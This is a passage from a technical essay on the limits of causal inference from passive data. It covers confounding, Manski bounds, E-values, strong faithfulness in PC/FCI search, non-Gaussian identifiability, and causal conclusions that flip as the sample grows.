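Glymour, Spirtes and Richardson replied in the same volume that a fixed prior does converge. Every row of the table, including the last, eventually falls to zero. In Robins and colleagues' later summary of the mathematics, this happens for any smooth prior that gives the true graph some probability. It seems odd to let a prior shrink as the sample grows, since nobody's belief about confounding should change because a hospital kept more files. Robins and colleagues answer that they use a shrinking prior to describe one that is small compared with the sample in hand, not a belief that changes.

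The two sides agree about the mathematics but disagree about which comparison matters. With a million records, 1/√*n* is 1 in 1,000, and the question is whether the chance that nothing confounds X and Y is well above or well below that. The answer depends on the subject. Robins and Wasserman think the chance is usually below 1/√*n* in epidemiology, econometrics and the social sciences, and that most people who work in those fields would agree.

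Glymour (1999), in *Rabbit Hunting*, a reply to the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, warns that observational inference would be hopeless if we gave cancellation serious prior weight. He thinks this would undermine experiments too. In Texas and Georgia, researchers randomly chose newly released prisoners to receive monthly payments, and a year later found no difference in rearrests. The project leaders nevertheless concluded that the payments reduced crime. They reasoned that the money had discouraged people from working, that unemployment leads to crime, and that the payments must therefore have had an offsetting benefit of the same size. The sociologist Hans Zeisel resigned from the project's committee in protest.

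The example is a good warning against inventing cancellations, but it doesn't fully apply to passive data. The experiment measured the total effect of the payments on rearrests, which was about zero, and only the paths behind that effect remained in dispute. When the cancellation comes from a hidden confounder in passive data, the total effect itself is in doubt.

A more serious weakness of the 1999 argument is that it counts every confounder, however weak. A hidden cause that contributes 0.001 to a correlation makes "no confounder" false, but it can hide only a tiny effect. If most confounders are that weak, the table exaggerates the problem. Robins and Wasserman conclude, more moderately than their title suggests, that passive data can never reliably rule *small* effects in or out, and that even a fairly large association shouldn't be called causal without background knowledge. So in practice,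 the strength of the confounding matters more than whether there is any.

### What a large sample does to a small bias

Suppose X has no effect on Y, but a hidden cause accounts for 5% of the variation in each, giving X and Y a correlation of 0.05. The usual test statistic is about *r*√*n*, and by convention a value above 1.96 is significant. With 1,000 records it is about 1.6, so a careful analyst reports nothing. With a million records it is about 50, the p-value has more than 500 zeros after the decimal point, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.048 to 0.052. That interval is an excellent estimate of the correlation, but it is a worse interval for the effect than the one from 1,000 records, which included the true value of zero.

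Ramos (2026), in *Asymptotic emergence of statistically supported false causal interpretation under unmeasured confounding*, turns this into a general result. Suppose a dataset omits the true cause of a disease, and that cause influences many recordable variables that don't themselves affect the disease. As the dataset gains columns, it will come to include some of these variables, and with enough rows, tests will detect their association with the disease. An analyst who treats each detected association as causal will then report a false cause with probability approaching one. The proof takes four short steps, and Ramos doesn't present it as a new discovery about confounding, but it fairly describes what happens when an agent searches ever larger files and assumes there are no unmeasured confounders.

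Agents that test thousands of pairs usually correct for the number of tests. This doesn't protect against confounding, though a reader could easily think it does. The most common correction limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among those reported. Suppose an agent tests 10,000 pairs on a million records, and none of the pairs has a causal effect. In 4,000 pairs, a hidden cause produces a correlation of 0.05, and the other 6,000 are uncorrelated. With the rate set at 5%, the standard procedure will report about 4,124 pairs: all 4,000 confounded ones and about 124 of the uncorrelated ones. Only about 3% of the reported correlations are false, which is within the limit, but all 4,124 would be false as causal claims.

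The stricter Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, would remove nearly all of the 124 and keep the 4,000. Repeating the study on another million records would do the same. Ramos stresses that the remaining errors don't come from p-hacking or careless testing, and that they tend to replicate because the associations are real. Calibrating the tests on pairs already known to have no effect can help, but the ordinary corrections don't include this step.

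Patel, Ioannidis and Manrai (2026) mined 20 years of US health surveys in this way in *An atlas of exposome–phenome associations in health and disease risk*. They estimated 123,774 associations between 619 exposures, such as nutrients, pollutants and signs of smoking, and 305 measurements of the body. Of these associations, 15,386 were significant at a 5% false discovery rate and 5,674 were significant after Bonferroni correction. In a typical Bonferroni-significant pair, the exposure explained 0.6% of the variation in the measurement, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.08, which is not much larger than the spurious correlation in the example above.

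Patel and colleagues present these as associations and say that the correlations among exposures complicate any causal reading. When they adjusted for age, sex, income, education and ethnicity, 932 of the significant associations changed sign. For example, people with more cadmium in their blood had a higher body mass index before the adjustment and a lower one after it. Some unrecorded traits probably confound the associations too. Other confounders may be recorded in the data but not adjusted for. Slama, Siroux and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance and challenges of exposome studies for environmental health research*, point out that testing exposures one at a time doesn't control for confounding by the other exposures.

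A language model's general knowledge may not help much in sorting such a list. In *Comparing Observational Exposure-Phenotype Correlations With Large Language Model Predictions*, Patel, Manrai and colleagues asked a 2024 OpenAI model to predict 1,500 associations from the same surveys. Its predictions matched the sign in the data for 65% of the pairs that had passed the Bonferroni correction, but for just 43% of those that had passed only the false discovery rate threshold. Even perfect agreement would not have shown which associations were causal.

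### The guarantee that survives

For a yes-or-no outcome, an analyst can still give a range that contains the true effect in at least 95% of samples, however strong the hidden confounders are. The hospital's range of −50 to +50 points was one example. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990.

Suppose a file covers a large group of unemployed people, half of whom took a training course. A year later, 60% of those who took it are in work, compared with 40% of the others. Let Y₁ be 1 if a person would be in work after taking the course and 0 if not, and define Y₀ the same way for that person without the course. The effect on that person is Y₁ − Y₀, but the file contains only one of the two values.

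| | Share of people | Known | Possible effect on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course, in work | 30% | Y₁ = 1 | 0 or +1 |
| Course, out of work | 20% | Y₁ = 0 | 0 or −1 |
| No course, in work | 20% | Y₀ = 1 | 0 or −1 |
| No course, out of work | 30% | Y₀ = 0 | 0 or +1 |

The causal effect is the average over everyone. At most, all the people who could have gained did gain and nobody lost, which gives 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. At worst, it is −(0.2 + 0.2) = −0.4. In general, if a share *p* took the course and the employment rates with and without it are *a* and *b*, the effect θ satisfies

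−[p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b] ≤ θ ≤ pa + (1 − p)(1 − b).

As the table shows, such a range is always one unit wide and includes zero, because the four shares add up to one and none can be negative. A cleverer method can't shrink the range, because each value in it is the true effect for some mixture of people that would produce the same file. Before seeing any data, the analyst knew only that the effect was between −1 and 1. The file halves that range, and more records of the same two variables won't narrow it further.

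What more records can do is locate the two ends more precisely. Both ends are simple frequencies, so with 10,000 people the standard error of each is at most half a percentage point, and a range from −0.41 to 0.61 is wide enough to allow for sampling error. This holds in every possible world, including those with near-cancellation. (Wasserman's notes give the entire real line as the only valid confidence interval, which is too pessimistic for a yes-or-no outcome.)

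### Buying a narrower range

Further assumptions can narrow the range. If the course never leaves anyone out of work who would otherwise have had a job, nobody in the table can have an effect of −1, and the range becomes 0 to 0.6. Suppose instead that the people who took the course would have had at least as high an employment rate as the others if both groups had taken it or if neither had. Then at most 60% of everyone would be in work with the course and at least 40% without it, so the effect can't exceed 0.2. Together, the two assumptions give a range of 0 to 0.2.

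Either assumption could be false. A long course might keep someone from taking an available job, and the people who sign up might have the worst prospects. But a reader can see what each assumption contributes and reject one without discarding the whole analysis.

Some assumptions are strong enough for the bounds to exclude zero. In 1997 Balke and Pearl worked out the tightest bounds on a treatment's average effect in studies where a lottery decides who is offered the treatment but people choose whether to take it. They sorted people into 16 types by how they would respond to the offer and how the treatment would affect their outcome, then found the largest and smallest average effects among all the mixtures of types that fit the data.

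Suppose a lottery decides who may take the course, and 80% of the winners take it. Of all the winners, 48% take the course and are in work a year later. Of the losers, who can't take it, 35% are in work. The lottery makes the two groups alike, so 35% of everyone would be in work if nobody took the course. If everybody took it, the figure would be between 48% and 68%, depending on how the 20% who declined would have done. The effect is therefore between 13 and 33 percentage points, provided that winning the lottery affects employment only through the course. With passive data, the analyst has to find something that happened to work like a lottery and argue that it did.

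### How strong would the confounder have to be?

In a *sensitivity analysis*, the analyst calculates how much hidden confounding would overturn a result. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (Xiang, Zhang and Feng, 2026) describes how Cornfield and colleagues used this reasoning in 1959 to defend the link between smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers. To explain all of that difference, a hidden trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody knew of any such trait, so Cornfield's group concluded that confounding alone could not explain the association.

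VanderWeele and Ding's *E-value*, which they introduced in 2017, puts this on a common scale. Suppose a hidden trait is E times as common among the exposed and makes the outcome E times as likely. The most it can inflate a risk ratio is by a factor of E²/(2E − 1). Setting this equal to the observed ratio RR and solving gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

In the training example, RR is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so E = 1.5 + √0.75, or about 2.4. A trait that was 2.4 times as common among people who took the course, and made people 2.4 times as likely to find work, could account for the whole difference. Motivation might be such a trait. For the smokers' ratio of nine, the E-value is about 17.5.

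Paul Rosenbaum's method measures confounding by how much it changes the odds of exposure. The analyst pairs each trained person with an untrained one who has the same recorded traits, and assumes that hidden differences multiply the odds that one rather than the other took the course by at most Γ. If Γ is 1, both were equally likely to take it. Suppose that among 1,000 pairs there are 360 in which only the trained person is in work and 160 in which only the untrained person is. If the course has no effect, the trained person should be the one in work in at most Γ/(1 + Γ) of these 520 pairs, apart from chance. The observed share is 69%. The result stays significant at the 5% level (one-sided) until Γ reaches about 1.9. A million pairs in the same proportions would raise this limit only to about 2.24, and no number of pairs would raise it past 360/160 = 2.25.

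These thresholds don't measure how likely such a confounder is to exist. In *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis*, Costa (2026) tries to estimate that probability by putting a prior distribution on the strength of confounding. In one study, people with more PCBs (a group of industrial pollutants) in their blood had 2.41 times the risk of high blood pressure, which gives an E-value of 4.25. Costa puts the probability of confounding strong enough to explain away this association at about 0.4%.

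That looks much too low. In Costa's model, the true ratio is the observed ratio divided by the total distortion, so a distortion of 2.41 would already wipe out the association. The 4.25 figure instead measures how strong each of the confounder's two links would have to be to do this. Costa's prior puts the probability of a distortion of at least 2.41 at about 8%, and doubling the prior's scale raises it to 38%. Costa acknowledges that the data cannot separate the effect from the confounding, so the result depends heavily on what the analyst believed beforehand.

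Xiang and colleagues found a similar gap between calculation and judgment when they gave four language models the results of four published studies. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini calculated all 11 E-values correctly without being given the formula, while DeepSeek was off by up to 0.23. The models agreed less about what the values meant. The E-value for smoking and a lung-scarring disease was 3.69. ChatGPT and Claude rated hidden confounding "unlikely" to explain the association, while Gemini and DeepSeek answered "possibly".

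Recording many confounders doesn't necessarily make a result safer. According to Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding*, controlling for proxies of a hidden confounder can make a result more sensitive to the confounding that remains.

### Are such ranges too wide to use?

An official who must decide whether to fund the course may find "somewhere between −0.4 and 0.6" useless. People who favour bounds reply that the wide range is itself a result, because it shows how much the data leave open. If another analyst reports an effect of 0.2, give or take a percentage point, that margin covers only sampling error, and the range is so much narrower because the analyst assumed that the two groups were alike. Ramos makes the related point that estimating an effect does not make the causal assumptions any more or less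 reasonable.

A wide range can still guide a decision. Suppose an official ignores the cost and wants to limit the worst possible regret. Funding the course for everyone risks a loss of 40 points, and funding it for nobody risks forgoing a gain of 60. Offering it to 60% of people limits the regret to 24 points in either case. Choosing those people by lottery also gives the official a randomized experiment.

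The objection is stronger when the question is whether there is any effect at all. Without further assumptions the bounds always include zero, so an analyst who reported only the bounds could never have concluded that smoking causes cancer. Cornfield's group could conclude this because the association was very large and they knew enough about smokers to doubt that any hidden trait was strong enough to explain it. Most of the associations in Patel and colleagues' atlas are so weak that an ordinary hidden cause could produce them, so it is hard to justify reporting more than a range for those.

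## Second view: stronger assumptions restore the guarantee

The researchers who built the search procedures used the 2003 theorem to decide which assumption to strengthen. Faithfulness rules out effects that cancel exactly but allows effects that nearly cancel, and the theorem's proof depends on these near-cancellations. Also in 2003, Zhang and Spirtes proposed ruling out both. They proved that this restores the guarantee, even when there may be hidden confounders.

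### How a search turns independences into arrows

Suppose the house's winter log has four columns: how cold it was, how many baths people took, how much gas the boiler burned, and the gas bill. The number of baths doesn't depend on the cold. Cold and baths both raise gas use, and the bill depends only on gas use. The analyst has only the log and doesn't know any of these relationships.

PC, the best-known search procedure, assumes there are no hidden confounders. It starts with a line between every pair of variables and deletes a line whenever the two variables are independent, either overall or when some of the others are held fixed. Cold and baths are unrelated overall, so PC deletes the line between them. Cold and the bill are unrelated among nights with equal gas use, and so are baths and the bill, so PC deletes those two lines as well. The three remaining lines connect gas to cold, baths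 and the bill.

PC then determines the direction of each link. Cold and baths are both linked to gas but are unrelated to each other. If gas affected either of them, they would be related, so both arrows must point into gas. Cold and the bill become independent only when gas is held fixed, so gas can't be their common effect. Since the arrow from cold already points into gas, the last arrow must point from gas to the bill.

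Without the column for baths, PC would delete the line between cold and the bill and then stop. Two chains and a common cause would all fit the data, so it would return the other two lines without arrowheads, meaning that their direction is undetermined. Researchers call this a *constraint-based search*, because each independence limits which graphs are possible.

A related procedure, FCI, allows for hidden confounders. It leaves open whether cold affects gas or some hidden factor links them, but it keeps the arrow from gas to the bill, for the same reason that ruled out the unrecorded guests in the earlier version of this example.

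Each of these steps relies on a test. If a correlation is small but not zero, the test may miss it, and PC will delete a line that should have stayed. One such mistake can also make PC point other arrows the wrong way.

### Forbidding near-cancellation

Zhang and Spirtes work with linear models and Normal noise, where independence is the same as a partial correlation of zero. (A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two variables when others are held fixed.) They call their assumption *λ-strong-faithfulness*, where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. For every pair of variables *a* and *b*, and every set *C* of the others,

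|ρ(a, b | C)| > λ, unless the graph forces ρ(a, b | C) to be zero.

Setting λ to zero gives ordinary faithfulness. In the smoking example, where a hidden cause could cancel the effect of 0.72, ordinary faithfulness excludes only a coefficient of exactly −0.8. Setting λ to 0.05 excludes every coefficient between about −0.856 and −0.744.

The analyst can now calculate a sample size in advance. The house log has six pairs of variables and four choices of what to hold fixed for each pair, which makes 24 partial correlations. To keep the total chance of any mistake below 5%, allow each test 0.05/24, or about 0.2%. By a standard approximation, the error of an estimated correlation is about 1/√*n*. The cutoff between "zero" and "not zero" must then lie at least 3.08 standard errors above zero and 2.87 below the threshold, so

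λ ≥ (3.08 + 2.87)/√n, or roughly n ≥ (5.94/λ)².

For λ = 0.05, this is about 14,000 records. With ten variables, there are 11,520 partial correlations, but the required sample is only slightly more than twice as large.

| Threshold λ | 4 variables | 10 variables |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14,000 records | 33,000 records |
| 0.01 | 350,000 records | 820,000 records |
| 0.001 | 35 million records | 82 million records |

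The assumption becomes much stronger as variables are added, even though the table makes the added burden look small. With ten variables, up to 11,520 numbers must all fall outside the range between zero and λ, rather than 24.

Zhang and Spirtes prove that under this assumption PC and FCI are uniformly consistent without modification. But the thresholds can't be very high. For example, if three independent variables all affect a fourth, their correlations with it can't all exceed 0.577, or together they would explain more than 100% of its variation.

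### Allowing weak arrows

Strong faithfulness also excludes weak effects, which are much more ordinary than near-cancellations. If baths raise gas use only slightly, with a correlation of 0.03, the assumption fails at λ = 0.05 even though nothing cancels. Most things we measure presumably have many weak causes. Analysts usually hope to ignore these causes, but strong faithfulness requires them to assume that they don't exist.

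In the same paper, Zhang and Spirtes suggest a milder assumption, that a small partial correlation implies a small direct effect. They point out that social scientists already assume something like this when they drop insignificant variables from a regression. The assumption permits weak arrows, which can again make it hard to tell which way another arrow points. PC used cold and baths to infer that gas affects the bill, but if cold and baths have almost no influence on gas, a graph with the arrow between gas and the bill reversed fits nearly as well.

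The proposed solution is to check those two links and return "no conclusion" if either falls below a fixed size. Part of the threshold then becomes a rule for abstaining instead of an assumption about the world, so anyone can check whether the data meet it. But this solution doesn't work if a hidden confounder may link one of the outer variables to the bill.

*A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* weakens the assumption further by restricting only *triangles*, which are sets of three variables with a direct arrow between each pair. For each pair in a triangle, the partial correlation must be at least *k* times the strength of their direct arrow, where *k* is a small positive number. If the third variable is a common effect of the pair, this must be true for every set of variables held fixed that includes the third variable. Otherwise,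 it must be true for every set that excludes it.

The thermostat is such a triangle. If the direct cooling again has strength *a* and the boiler's contribution is *bc*, the assumption requires, among other things, that

|bc − a| ≥ k × a.

With *k* = 0.1, the boiler can offset either at most 90% of the cooling or at least 110% of it. A direct effect of 0.5 must therefore leave a correlation of at least 0.05, but an effect of 0.02 may leave one as small as 0.002.

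Cancellation outside triangles is less of a problem, because a careful search can detect it. Suppose a drug affects strokes only by lowering blood pressure, which prevents strokes, and by thickening the blood, which causes them, and the two effects cancel. The drug and strokes are then independent overall, and also independent among patients with the same blood pressure and blood thickness. By PC's rule, the first fact implies that blood pressure is a common effect of the drug and strokes, while the second implies that it isn't. PC uses whichever it finds first. A more cautious version checks for both and marks the case as ambiguous.

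The estimator in that paper builds on this cautious search. For each pair of variables, it returns zero, a number for the strength of the arrow, or "Unknown". If a final check finds that the graph doesn't fit the data, it returns "Unknown" for every pair. Otherwise, it returns zero for pairs without a direct arrow and uses regression to estimate the arrows into any variable whose arrows all have a known direction. For any margin of error, a single sample size is then enough to limit the chance that a reported number is off by more than that margin. If the estimator overlooks an arrow of strength 0.001 and reports zero, it is off by only 0.001.

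In the thermostat example, the estimator would return "Unknown" for all three arrows if the time order were unknown, because a full triangle has no independences from which to infer direction. The assumption keeps the analyst from wrongly reporting zero, but it doesn't supply the answer. The method also requires a fixed list of variables, no variable that is almost determined by the others, and no hidden confounders. Spirtes and Zhang list the extension to hidden confounders as an open problem and say it is unclear whether their weaker assumption is much more likely to be true.

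*Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (Wang, 2023) extends the result to nonlinear relationships. It defines the strength of an arrow from X to Y as the largest change in Y's distribution that changing X can produce while Y's other direct causes stay fixed. The distributions must be smooth, and no value may be too rare. But the method is much slower. If Y has three direct causes, halving the error takes roughly 64 times as many records, compared with four times for an ordinary correlation. The search also has to consider every possible set of variables to hold fixed, which for 20 variables means about 50 million tests.

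This extension still covers only graphs without cycles or hidden confounders. Wang studies feedback separately, as a problem of finding cycles that involve hidden variables, but doesn't prove uniform consistency for that problem. Zhang and Spirtes state that strong faithfulness restores the guarantee for an existing search that allows feedback, provided there are no hidden confounders. So none of these results is enough for an agent that can rule out neither hidden confounders nor weak causes.

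### Finding the direction from the noise

Another approach relies on the shape of the noise rather than on independences between variables. Suppose X is a coin toss worth +1 or −1, and Y is X plus a second, independent toss. If we predict Y from X, the error is the second toss, which is independent of X. If we predict X from Y, the best linear prediction is Y/2. Its error is zero when Y is 2 or −2, and +1 or −1 when Y is 0. This error is uncorrelated with Y, but its size depends on Y, so a linear model with independent noise fits only from X to Y.

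If both the cause and the noise are Normal, this clue disappears, because errors that are uncorrelated with the predictor are then also independent of it. Shimizu and colleagues proved in 2006 that unlimited data identify the whole graph of a linear model if the noise is non-Normal and there are no hidden confounders. The result does not assume faithfulness, so it holds even when effects cancel.

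Genin, in *Statistical Undecidability in Linear, Non-Gaussian Causal Models* (2021), describes a stronger result that Genin and Conor Mayo-Wilson had published the year before. They call a question *statistically decidable* if, for any small α, there is a method that

- gives a wrong answer with probability at most α at every sample size, and
- converges on the right answer as the data grow.

The direction of an arrow is decidable in this sense. For example, a simple procedure can test both directions and give a verdict only when it rejects exactly one. The verdict is wrong only if the test rejected the true direction, which a valid 5% test does at most 5% of the time, however small the sample.

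The two literatures use "uniform" differently. Under the 2003 definition, "no decision" is never an error, so a decidable question about direction already meets it. Genin uses the word only for a stricter standard, which also requires the method to reach a verdict by a sample size known in advance. Linear models with non-Normal noise don't meet that standard, because the noise may be almost Normal.

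An agent may need many records when the noise is close to Normal. Excess kurtosis, a common measure of departure from the Normal shape, is zero for Normal noise and −1.2 for noise spread evenly over a range. Just detecting an excess kurtosis of 0.1 takes about 19,000 records, and detecting 0.01 takes about 1.9 million.

Hidden confounders remove the error bound. To see why, let U and V be independent and non-Normal, let A and B be independent and Normal with equal variance, and suppose the file contains

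X = U + A + B and Y = U + V + 2A.

This is the same as Y = X + (V + A − B). Because A + B and A − B are independent, the noise in Y is independent of X, and the file looks as if X raises Y one for one with no confounder. But it is also the same as X = Y − V − A + B, where V and A are hidden common causes, Y raises X one for one, and X has no effect on Y.

The assumptions exclude the second world because some of its noise is Normal and V's two routes to X cancel. Genin proves that a slight change to that world removes both violations, which leaves two permitted worlds with nearly the same data and opposite arrows. The simple procedure fails because it compares only the two directions without confounding, and in the second world the true direction should be rejected when it is tested without confounding. If faithfulness holds, some methods still settle on the right direction eventually, which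 is the weaker standard that the third view accepts.

Genin considers three ways to recover the bound. The first is, again, to assume strong faithfulness. The second is to assume that the noise stays a fixed distance from Normal. The third is to assume that no noise term contains a Normal part, as those in the example do, which Genin finds almost as plausible as non-Normality itself. A slightly stronger version of this third condition, which also covers combinations of noise terms, makes direction decidable with hidden confounders. Quantities that can't fall below zero, such as gas readings, contain no Normal part. But the result requires linear relationships, and the analyst will still have to wait for more data when the noise is nearly Normal.

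With a hidden confounder, two faithful models can match all the data and agree on the direction of the arrow but imply effects of different sizes. *Causal Effect Identification in lvLiNGAM from Higher-Order Cumulants* (Tramontano, Kivva and colleagues, 2025) proves that the effect is identified if the data also include a proxy for the confounder, or an instrument, which is a variable that works like the lottery for the training course. *Linear SCM Identification in the Presence of Confounders and Gaussian Noise* (Sanjaroon and Ramazi, 2025) gives conditions under which a linear model with confounders is still identifiable when some of its noise is Normal. Both results assume unlimited data, and neither limits the chance of error in a real sample.

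### Confidence sets for graphs

An analyst can test every candidate graph and keep all those that the data don't reject, rather than choosing one. By the Markov condition, every independence that the true graph implies holds. So if the test of each graph has a 5% error rate, the true graph stays in the set in at least 95% of samples. When there are no hidden variables and the models are linear with Normal noise, this works without assuming any form of faithfulness.

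The drawback is that some graphs always stay in the set. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences, so no data can count against it. The four variables in the house log allow 24 such graphs, one for each order. In half of them the bill comes before gas, so gas has no effect on the bill. Like the bounds in the previous section, the set is valid but never rules out "no effect".

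Strong faithfulness rules out those graphs. With λ = 0.05, a direct arrow between cold and the bill would have to leave a partial correlation above 0.05 even among nights with equal gas use. With 14,000 records, the analyst can tell that no such correlation exists. In at least 95% of samples, only the true graph will remain, with its arrow from gas to the bill.

The analyst can then estimate the effect of gas on the bill, but an ordinary 95% interval assumes the graph is correct. If the search has a 5% chance of choosing the wrong graph and the interval has a 5% chance of missing the true effect, the combined procedure may fail up to 10% of the time. Limiting each chance to 2.5% keeps the combined failure rate at or below 5%. An agent that searches for a graph and then reports the usual regression interval has not made this correction.

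*Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery* (2026), which deals with the direction of an arrow between two variables, observes that standard software offers little support for formal inference. Researchers had already suggested leaving the direction open when a test rejects both directions or neither, but they didn't clearly specify what each outcome means. The two outcomes call for different responses, because rejecting both directions means some assumption is probably false, perhaps due to a hidden confounder, while rejecting neither may just mean the sample is too small. The paper also warns that the assumptions behind Genin and Mayo-Wilson's guarantee may often fail in practice.

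### A threshold that the data cannot confirm

The main objection to strong faithfulness is that the analyst can't check λ from the data. Suppose the partial correlation between cold and the bill in the house log is 0.002, with a standard error of 0.008. The true value could be zero because there is no arrow, zero because a real effect and another path cancel, or a small nonzero value such as 0.004. The analyst concludes that there is no arrow only because the assumption excludes the other two possibilities.

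Data can show that the assumption is false but can't fully confirm it. The assumption implies that no partial correlation lies strictly between zero and λ. With a million records, the standard error is about 0.001, so an estimate of 0.02 would show that the assumption is false for λ = 0.05. Large files of health data probably contain many correlations of that size. Even if a file contained none, the analyst would still have to assume that the zero correlations come from missing arrows and not from cancellation, which is only partly testable.

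Zhang and Spirtes reply that assumptions of this kind are "close to necessary" for uniform consistency without substantial background knowledge. The proof of the 2003 theorem supports their claim, since any assumption that restores the guarantee must ensure that worlds with different effects produce data that differ by at least some minimum amount.

This seems right, but it shows only that some threshold is necessary, not that the assumption holds at any particular one. Choosing a very small λ makes the assumption weaker but requires much more data. Suppose an effect and a hidden path are each equally likely to contribute anything from −0.5 to 0.5 to a correlation. The chance that their sum lies within 0.05 of zero is about 10%. Reducing λ to 0.005 cuts this to about 1%, but the required sample grows a hundredfold. How often real systems come that close to cancelling is an empirical question,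 and the answer may be very different from these figures. As Genin remarks, critics who already reject ordinary faithfulness won't find a stronger version any more acceptable.

An agent that relies on such a threshold should therefore state it in the conclusion. Reporting that it ran PC "at the 5% level" isn't enough, because that figure limits how often a test finds a correlation that isn't there, but not how often the search misses a real one. With 10,000 records and four variables, the earlier formula gives λ = 5.94/√10,000, or about 0.06. The agent could then write: "Gas use affects the bill. The chance that the search chose the wrong graph is at most 5%, provided that the relationships are linear with Normal noise, nothing is hidden, and every nonzero partial correlation is larger than 0.06."

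A reader who knows the subject can dispute each of those conditions. The reader also needs to know whether somebody fixed the threshold before the analysis, how many arrows the search left undirected or ambiguous, and whether any estimates fell clearly between zero and λ. An agent can run the search at fifty settings in a few minutes and report the one with the tidiest graph. The 5% in its conclusion would then mean very little, even if every condition were true.

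## Third view: accept conclusions that may be reversed

A third group gives verdicts on whether an effect exists, instead of reporting only bounds, and does so without assuming there is no near-cancellation, which the data can't confirm. In exchange, they give up knowing in advance how much data is enough. Most are philosophers who work on learning theory, the mathematical study of what a method can learn from data. They ask that a method reach the truth eventually and by a reasonably direct route.

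The idea goes back to the American philosopher Charles Peirce. He imagined an ancient Greek who saw the tide rise every half-day and concluded that it always would. Peirce's only defence of this inference was that the method behind it "must eventually correct any error that it leads us into". Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, develops this into the rule that a method is justified only if it meets the highest standard achievable for the question.

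### A ladder of standards

The table lists four standards, from strictest to weakest, with a question for which each is attainable.

| Standard | What the method must do | Where some method can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence | Give the right answer with high probability from one known sample size onward, in every possible world | Whether an effect is zero or at least some fixed size, in a randomised experiment |
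| Convergence with bounded error | Reach the right answer eventually, with at most a 5% chance (say) of a wrong one at every sample size | Which way an arrow points, with linear relationships, non-Normal noise and nothing hidden |
| Pointwise convergence | Reach the right answer eventually in every possible world, with no limit on errors before then | Which graphs fit, with Normal noise, faithfulness and nothing hidden |
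| Convergence almost everywhere | Reach the right answer eventually, except in a negligible set of worlds | The same question for variables with a few values each, without faithfulness |

All four eventually require an answer, so a method that abstains forever fails. The 2003 theorem, by contrast, treats "no decision" as harmless however long it lasts.

Some methods limit only one kind of error. *Causal Link Discovery with Unequal Edge Error Tolerance* (Shaska and Mitra, 2025) presents an algorithm for linear models with Normal noise that limits the rate of false positives at finite sample sizes. This suits an analyst who minds a false link more than a missing one, although a missing link can also cause another link to be given the wrong direction.

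### How more data can reverse an arrow

Suppose a health app records how much coffee people drink, how long they sleep, how good their mood is and how sunny the day was. It stores daily totals, so the time order is unknown. Every variable has a standard deviation of 1, the noise is Normal and nothing is hidden. The truth, which the analyst doesn't know, is

sleep = −0.5 × coffee + noise,
mood = 0.6 × sleep + 0.32 × coffee + 0.002 × sunshine + noise.

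Coffee makes people sleep less, which lowers their mood, but it also raises it directly. The two effects nearly cancel, leaving a correlation of −0.3 + 0.32 = 0.02 between coffee and mood. The analyst runs PC, the search procedure from the previous section, on larger and larger datasets.

| Records | What the tests typically find | Verdict on sleep and mood |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Coffee and mood look unrelated | Mood affects sleep |
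| 100,000 | Coffee and mood are related | Direction unknown |
| 10 million | Sunshine is related to mood but not to sleep | Sleep affects mood |

With 1,000 records, a standard 5% test misses the correlation of 0.02 between coffee and mood about 90% of the time. The two then look unrelated to each other but linked to sleep, so PC's output shows both as causes of sleep. With 100,000 records, the test almost always finds the correlation, which removes the evidence that mood causes sleep. Detecting sunshine's correlation of 0.002 with mood takes another hundredfold increase, to 10 million records. Once the test finds it, sunshine and sleep are unrelated to each other but both linked to mood, so PC reverses the earlier arrow and shows sleep as a cause of mood.

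The first verdict implies that sleeping longer would do nothing for people's mood, but an extra standard deviation of sleep raises it by 0.6. A second sample of 1,000 would probably give the same wrong verdict, so repeating the study wouldn't reveal the mistake. The data doesn't settle the last verdict either, because sunshine might affect sleep both directly and through mood, with the two effects nearly cancelling. In that case, mood would affect sleep.

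Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2012) prove in *Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification* that no method that converges in every possible world can avoid such reversals. Their theorem covers linear models with Normal noise and models in which each variable takes a few values. It assumes faithfulness and no hidden confounders, so the reversals occur even in a fairly favourable setting.

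The proof begins with a world in which a simple graph is true. A convergent method must return the arrow in that graph with, say, 99% probability at some sample size *n*₀. The proof then adds a few very weak links and reverses the arrow. If the links are weak enough, the distribution of *n*₀ records is almost the same as before, so the method still returns the old arrow about 99% of the time. But it must converge in this second world too, so at some larger size *n*₁ it returns the reversed arrow. A third world can be so close to the second that the method returns the old arrow at *n*₀ and the reversed arrow at *n*₁, then switches back at *n*₂.

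The argument works no matter how strong the arrow is or how good the evidence for it seemed. Abstaining only delays the first conclusion, because the method must eventually reach one in the simple world. The number of possible reversals depends on how many recorded variables seem unconnected to the rest, since the new links come from these variables. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson think the supply of such variables is practically endless, because there is always something else to measure.

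They also simulated the problem by drawing samples of various sizes from a single network, 100 at each size, and running four search methods on them. As sample size increased, three of the methods (PC, its cautious version CPC, and FCI) tended to return the true arrow, then its reverse, then the true arrow again. The fourth, GES, which scores whole graphs for fit and simplicity, dropped the true arrow but was slow to adopt the false one. After a small change to the coefficients, GES also reversed the arrow.

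If the noise is non-Normal and there are no hidden variables, an agent can avoid reversing its causal conclusions. But Kelly and Mayo-Wilson point out that this requires drawing no causal conclusion until the data visibly depart from the linear Normal case.

### Why start with the simplest graph?

Even if some reversals are unavoidable, a method can avoid unnecessary ones. In *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, Mayo-Wilson and Kelly (2010) recommend adopting a theory only when it is the simplest one compatible with the effects detected so far, and keeping it until new effects rule it out. When several theories tie for simplest, the method should suspend judgment. In causal search, simpler graphs are roughly those with fewer arrows.

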